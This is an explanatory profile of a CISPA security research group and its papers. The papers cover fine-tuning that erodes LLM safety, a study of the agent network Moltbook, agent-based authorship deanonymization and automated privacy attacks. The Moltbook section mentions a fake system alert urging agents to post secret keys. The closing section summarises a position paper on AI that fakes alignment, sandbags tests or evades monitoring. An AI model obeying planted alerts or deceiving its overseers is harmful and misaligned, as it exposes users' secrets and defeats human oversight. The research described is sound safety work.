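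They studied LoRA, a popular and cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

Only $B$ and $A$ change in training. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 32 contain about 262,000 in total.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2. The probe learned to distinguish harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, its accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The internal signals that used to accompany refusals had changed and no longer reliably triggered them. In their explanation, harmless text also activates some of the weights behind refusals, so training on it alters those weights as a side effect.

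SaLoRA adds a fixed matrix $C$ that stops the adapter from writing over those signals. To compute it, Li and colleagues fed the original model about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and recorded each layer's outputs. They then found the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs (the top singular vectors) and put them in a matrix $U$. The fixed matrix is

$$C = I - UU^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Multiplying by $C$ removes the directions in $U$ and leaves the rest. The fine-tuned layer becomes

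$$W_{\text{new}} = W + C\,(BA - B_0A_0)$$

where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of $B$ and $A$. At the start the bracket is zero, so the model behaves exactly as before.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three outputs and the first one carries the safety signal. If the adapter's addition to these outputs is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1), $C$ changes it to (0, 0.2, −0.1). The model can still learn through the other two outputs.

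The protection is incomplete because each layer also receives the altered outputs of earlier layers. Even if the adapter adds nothing to the safety directions in one layer, these changed inputs may alter the signal that the layer's original weights produce.

To test it, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, then gave them harmful prompts and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers at rank 16. "Best repair" is the lowest rate from four existing methods for making a LoRA model safe again.

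| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with best repair | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral, 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 55.1% | 31.7% |

Mistral even became safer than it was before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that its safety features grew stronger relative to others that fine-tuning had weakened.

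SaLoRA's safety benefit did not reduce how well the model learned. After fine-tuning on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama 2 answered 62.9% correctly with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. This result depended on choosing good starting values for $B$ and $A$, because SaLoRA did worse than LoRA when it used LoRA's usual ones. Computing $C$ and the starting values took about seven minutes, compared with three hours of training.

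The harmful prompts in the test came from AdvBench, the same collection as the 300 used to compute $C$. They were different prompts but probably similar in kind, so the results are weaker evidence about harms that AdvBench does not cover. Developers have also since replaced all four models.

*CSULoRA* (2026) lists SaLoRA among the existing methods for this problem, but instead corrects the adapter after training. It weakens the directions that fit poorly with the model's safety training rather than deleting them. Unlike SaLoRA, it needs the version of the model from before safety training to find those directions.

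### The first days of Moltbook

In 2026 several of the group's papers were about agents, language models that can use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network that humans can read but where only agents are supposed to post, opened on 27 January. On 2 February, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues released *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), which they call the first large-scale study of Moltbook.

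They downloaded all 44,411 public posts up to the end of January. Two researchers labeled a random sample of 381 by topic and by level of harm, using five levels from safe to malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched their labels 92% of the time, so they used it to label the rest.

About a third of the posts were greetings and small talk, and a fifth were opinions on subjects such as philosophy and power. Overall, 73% were safe, 8% edgy, 10% toxic, 7% manipulative and 1.4% malicious. One malicious post was a fake system alert with instructions for agents to post their secret keys. While 93% of technical posts were safe, only 40% of political ones were. Posts about tokens and trading had the largest malicious share, at 6%.

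Busier hours had a larger share of harmful posts (toxic or worse), with a correlation of 0.77. In the busiest hour, on the afternoon of 31 January, the share reached 67%. Jiang and colleagues compare this to how people in a crowd can lose their individual judgement.

A simpler explanation for the peak may be that a single agent, Hackerclaw, produced most of it. That one hour contains 4,995 of the 8,244 harmful posts in the dataset, and only about 9% of posts outside it were harmful. The paper reports that Hackerclaw posted 4,535 nearly identical messages with slogans such as "No more humans", often seconds apart, although Moltbook's rules allowed one post every 30 minutes. The explanation holds if most of those messages fell in the busiest hour. The correlation is just as strong when calculated from the ranking of the hours, so it does not depend on that hour alone.

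It is also uncertain how much of Moltbook's content came from agents. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be posing as AI. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers almost the same days, found little sustained conversation and many posts with hardly any response. Jiang and colleagues' remarks on an emerging "AI civilization" therefore go well beyond what the data can support. In their dataset, 84% of the posts come from a single day, and Meta bought the site soon afterwards, in March, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

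### Identifying anonymous authors

Agents can also threaten people's privacy. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (February 2026), Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang tested whether an agent can work out who wrote an unsigned news article. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

It looks for possible authors, compares the article with their earlier work, and explains its conclusion. Asking the language model directly whether two articles have the same author worked poorly, because the model tended to report differences that weren't there. Zhang and Zhang therefore used ordinary software to measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and gave the model these numbers to reason about.

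In the first test, the agent had to pick out the articles by one known journalist, who had written half of the test set. With 500 earlier articles by that journalist, it reached an F1 score of 0.827, compared with 0.681 for the direct question. With ten articles, it scored 0.674. With ten possible journalists instead of one, the score fell to 0.363 even with 500 articles each.

The second test gave the agent no suspects. It never found the right author by searching the web. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, it named the right author first in 7.8% of cases and among its top three in 15.6%. This is far too unreliable to identify anyone, but it could give an investigator a lead. People who have already published a lot under their own names are most at risk, and a whistleblower who has never published anything would be much harder to find this way.

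The defence uses the agent's explanation of how it recognised an author. If the agent relied on long sentences and a favourite technical term, for instance, a language model rewrites the article to change those features.

| Version of the article | One known journalist (F1) | No suspects (right author in top three) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

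The guided rewrite brings the result of the first test close to the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhang and Zhang compared embeddings to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but this might miss a small but important factual change. The rewrites also target the features this agent relied on, so a different method might still recognise the author.

### InferPilot and the latest papers

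*InferPilot* (2026), presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, automates the kind of attack Zhang had worked on since 2018. It is for companies, auditors and regulators who want to know how much a machine-learning service leaks but lack the expertise to test it.

*AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the design. One agent reads a short description of the service and decides which of four attacks apply: membership inference, copying the model, reconstructing its training images, and inferring a trait such as gender that the model was not built to predict. It then starts a separate agent for each attack. Each of these agents chooses data and settings for a shadow model, runs a ready-made script and writes a report in plain language.

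They tested the system on 20 image classifiers they had trained themselves. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system completed every assessment, while a general-purpose research agent with the same scripts and data completed 26.3% of them. An average run took 17 minutes and cost 63 cents.

The agent's membership inference was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a human expert, and it beat the expert at copying models. But the expert used the default settings of ML-Doctor, an earlier tool from Zhang's group, for every target. The agent could also choose from the unused halves of the targets' training datasets, which made its task easier. An outside auditor would often have no data so similar. The membership inference scores are average accuracies, the kind of measure that Carlini and colleagues had criticised.

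Wu and colleagues did not test language models as targets, because strong attacks on them need more computing power than the team had. GPT-4o is now out of date, and the results depended heavily on the choice of model. The open models Mixtral and Llama 3.1 often got stuck repeating one action, while the later DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 18 of the 20 services.

By November 2026, CISPA's list of Zhang's publications also included two recent conference papers. GEO-Detective, which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision, examines how language-model agents can reveal where a photo was taken. The other, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is about preparing for AI systems that deceive their developers.

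## The research group, its collaborators and Zhang's public statements

Of the 120 conference papers in Zhang's January 2026 CV, only one, a 2019 study of hashtags, has no co-author. The others come mostly from his group at CISPA, which has roughly doubled in size since 2020, and from a few long-term collaborations.

### How the group grew

In June 2020, four months after joining the faculty, Zhang listed two doctoral students of his own, Xinlei He and Zheng Li, and six he supervised jointly with Michael Backes. By January 2026 he had three postdoctoral researchers, 17 doctoral students and two people in the preparatory phase for a doctorate.

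Comparing two students with 17 overstates the group's growth, because the later list does not separate Zhang's own students from those he shares with Backes. It includes shared students such as Ziqing Yang, who names both as advisers. Comparing eight with 17 is fairer, though the later list omits Minxing Zhang, a doctoral candidate whom Backes supervises and Yang Zhang advises.

Some members have stayed for several stages of their careers. Yihan Ma interned in the group in summer 2020 and became a doctoral student a year later. Yiting Qu, who led the group's work on hateful memes, defended her thesis in May 2025 and became a postdoctoral researcher in the group in November.

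The CVs contain little information about funding. In 2020 Zhang co-led a Helmholtz pilot project called TFDA, which had funding of about €120,000 over three years. Google made an unrestricted gift to the group in 2024.

### Where former members went

The posts in this table are those in Zhang's CV of January 2026.

| Former member | Role and years | Known for | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Salem | doctoral student, 2017–2022 | ML-Leaks; model hijacking, which makes a model secretly do a second task for the attacker | senior researcher, Microsoft Security Response Center |
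| Zheng Li | doctoral student, 2021–2023 | membership inference from the predicted class alone | full professor, Shandong University |
| Xinlei He | doctoral student, 2020–2023 | privacy attacks on graph models; detecting machine-written text | full professor, Wuhan University |
| Zhengyu Zhao | postdoc, 2022–2023 | data poisoning, or tampering with training data | full professor, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
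| Zeyang Sha | doctoral student, 2023–2024 | detecting AI-generated images, including DE-FAKE | senior algorithmic engineer, Ant Financial |
| Rui Wen | doctoral student, 2021–2025 | how training data affects attacks on models | assistant professor, Institute of Science Tokyo |

Xinlei He joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) as an assistant professor in February 2024 and seems to have moved to Wuhan since. Zheng Li and Tianshuo Cong, a former visiting student, now work at the university where Zhang studied.

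Sources differ on whether Min Chen belonged to Zhang's group. She was first author of its two main unlearning papers, and Zhang listed her in 2020 as a student he shared with Backes. However, CISPA describes her as a member of Backes's group, and she is not among the alumni in Zhang's later CV. She defended her thesis, *Understanding and Assessment of Privacy Risks in Machine Learning Systems* (Chen, 2024), in May 2024, with Zhang as one of the examiners.

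### Who has the ideas

Zhang is usually the last author on the group's papers, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. Some of his students' theses describe what he contributed, which author order does not show.

Qu's *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content* (2024) consists of four papers. Zhang proposed studying hateful memes with contrastive learning, and Savvas Zannettou added the idea of tracing how the memes evolve. Zhang also proposed measuring how readily text-to-image models produce unsafe images. He and Qu worked out the idea for UnsafeBench together. The idea for the fourth paper, on recognising AI-generated 3D shapes, came from Yun Shen and Zhikun Zhang. Qu ran the experiments for all four.

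The label-only attack that Zheng Li published with Zhang in 2021, by contrast, was Li's idea, according to his thesis, *On the privacy risks of machine learning models* (2023). Li also did the design, programming and evaluation, while Zhang helped write and review the paper. Zhang therefore appears to set the direction of some projects and support students' own ideas in others, though two theses are a small sample.

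### Current members

Several of the doctoral students on the January 2026 list led papers on language-model safety. Xinyue Shen was first author of "Do Anything Now" and HateBench, and has measured the misuse of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. Yixin Wu works on auditing models. She has worked on InferPilot's automated attacks, on how to tell whether a product was built with text from a language model, and on how text-to-image models can produce unsafe pictures from harmless prompts.

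Yukun Jiang led the Moltbook study and a 2025 paper on jailbreaks that give a language model two tasks at once. CISPA's list of Boyang Zhang's papers includes work on stealing information about models from plots in scientific papers and on making AI agents malfunction. Mingjie Li, a postdoc, was first author of SaLoRA.

### Lasting collaborations

Backes, CISPA's founding director, is Zhang's most consistent collaborator. He hosted Zhang as a postdoc, shares students with him, and co-authored 20 of Zhang's 27 conference papers from 2025.

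Zhang's papers with Jun Pang, his doctoral supervisor, are mostly about locations, friendships and hashtags. Their last joint conference paper dates from 2019, soon after Zhang turned to machine-learning models.

Mathias Humbert continued to collaborate with Zhang after that change. He brought experience with the privacy of medical data, and the two published at least one conference paper together every year from 2017 to 2024. Humbert was at the University of Lausanne by the time of Chen and colleagues' *Graph Unlearning*.

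Mario Fritz, a machine-learning researcher at CISPA, co-authored ML-Leaks and several later papers with Zhang, including GAN-Leaks (2020), on membership inference against models that generate data, and UnGANable (2023), on a defence against the manipulation of photos of faces. Neil Gong worked with Zhang on the MemGuard defence and on attacks that recover the connections in a graph from a model trained on it. These link-stealing attacks are similar to walk2friends, but they use a model's outputs instead of check-ins.

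Zannettou has contributed mainly to the work on online abuse. He was the last author of the 2020 study of anti-Chinese slurs, and he and Zhang have written 11 conference papers together. He belongs to the iDRAMA Lab, an international group that studies harmful behaviour online. Zhang is a more casual participant and says he sometimes chimes in "for the memes". Other members, including Jeremy Blackburn and Gianluca Stringhini, have written papers with Zhang, and Stringhini was an examiner of Qu's thesis.

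Yun Shen co-authored 23 of Zhang's conference papers from 2022 to 2025. The early ones include attacks on graph models, and the later ones include "Do Anything Now" and the study of misused GPTs, so this collaboration reflects the group's change of subject more closely than most.

### TrustAIRLab and SecurityNet

Zhang writes that his lab is "fully committed to open science". Under the name TrustAIRLab, it publishes code on GitHub and datasets on Hugging Face and Zenodo, two sites for sharing data. He describes the release as much of the lab's code and a curated selection of its datasets.

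In May 2024 the group released SecurityNet, a collection of more than 1,000 models for testing attacks and defences. Researchers in this field often train their own target models, and the choice of target can greatly affect the result, as with the heavily overfitted photo classifier in ML-Leaks. The SecurityNet paper instead examines models that other people have trained and made public, which gives a better idea of whether an attack would work outside the laboratory.

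Publishing attack code can help people check the results or test their own systems, but it can also help attackers. How much it helps attackers depends on the attack. Membership inference usually requires some skill and suitable data, whereas anybody can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot.

### From "Data Privacy" to "AI Safety"

Zhang's courses at Saarland University changed subject in the same way as his papers, but more slowly. His winter seminar was called "Data Privacy" from 2018 to 2020, "Privacy of Machine Learning" from 2021 to 2024, and "AI Safety" in 2025. His summer lecture course covered privacy-enhancing technologies until 2021, and was called "Machine Learning Privacy" in 2022 and "Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" from 2023.

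CISPA's *Machine Learning Privacy* (2022) covered only privacy, including membership inference and reconstructing training data. The next year's course added security and safety, with toxicity as one of the safety topics. But at least five of the 11 sessions on CISPA's 2023 schedule were wholly or partly about privacy attacks, and none had "safety" in its title. Members of the group taught seven of the sessions, including Zhao's on poisoning and Xinlei He's on attacks on graph models.

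CISPA was still running its winter seminar, *Privacy of Machine Learning*, in 2024/25, after Zhang's group had published its study of jailbreaks. The first three papers on that term's reading list are all by the group, and two of them are about membership inference.

Zhang taught a seminar called "Adversarial Machine Learning" in the summer of 2018 and has taught one on disinformation every summer since 2020. His 2021 seminar on machine-learning privacy won a Busy Beaver award, a teaching prize at the university.

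### What Zhang has said in public

Zhang seems to have said little about AI governance or long-term risk, apart from one position paper with many authors. His CV lists four press articles, all on more immediate problems. The Washington Post covered online racism against Asian people in April 2020, and Fast Company wrote about the "dark side" of ChatGPT in December 2022. In August 2023, New Scientist and the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova reported on tricks that make chatbots break their rules. The CV also lists nine keynote talks between 2022 and 2025, including one at a workshop on the safety of large models, but doesn't give their topics.

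CISPA's news coverage is easy to mistake for a statement of Zhang's views. Koltermann (2023), in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, reported on *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). *Unsafe Diffusion* tested four image generators with prompts from 4chan and Lexica, a website that collects prompts. About 14.6% of the resulting images were unsafe, rising to 18.9% for Stable Diffusion. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose the two sources for their link to unsafe content.

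The article describes three remedies: removing unsafe images from training data, filtering users' prompts, and finding and deleting unsafe images after people post them. It also quotes Qu calling for "strict regulation" to stop such images from circulating widely on mainstream platforms. All the quotations are Qu's, and the article mentions Zhang only as the head of her team, so it does not show whether he agrees with her about regulation.

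The position paper *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is about AI systems that deceive their developers. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, whether or not the system intends to deceive. For example, a model might comply with its training only to protect its existing preferences from change, deliberately do badly on a test to look less capable, or evade monitoring once in use. Duan and colleagues argue that such deception deserves priority because developers who cannot trust their own tests will struggle to find any other risk.

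They recommend that developers be careful about using a monitoring method as a training signal, because a model may learn to hide the behaviour the method is meant to catch. They also recommend checking whether a model can game safety tests, and adjusting its internal activity during those tests to suppress its awareness of being tested. Finally, they say developers should not deploy a system, even inside the company, if it can evade the controls on it and could plausibly cause severe harm.

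This is a much broader claim about AI risk than any in the group's studies of hate speech or privacy. But Zhang is the sixth of 24 authors and not one of the three core contributors, and the analysis draws on a workshop in Shanghai with 26 participants. His name on the paper suggests he supports its general argument, but does not show how likely he thinks such deception is or what laws, if any, he would want.
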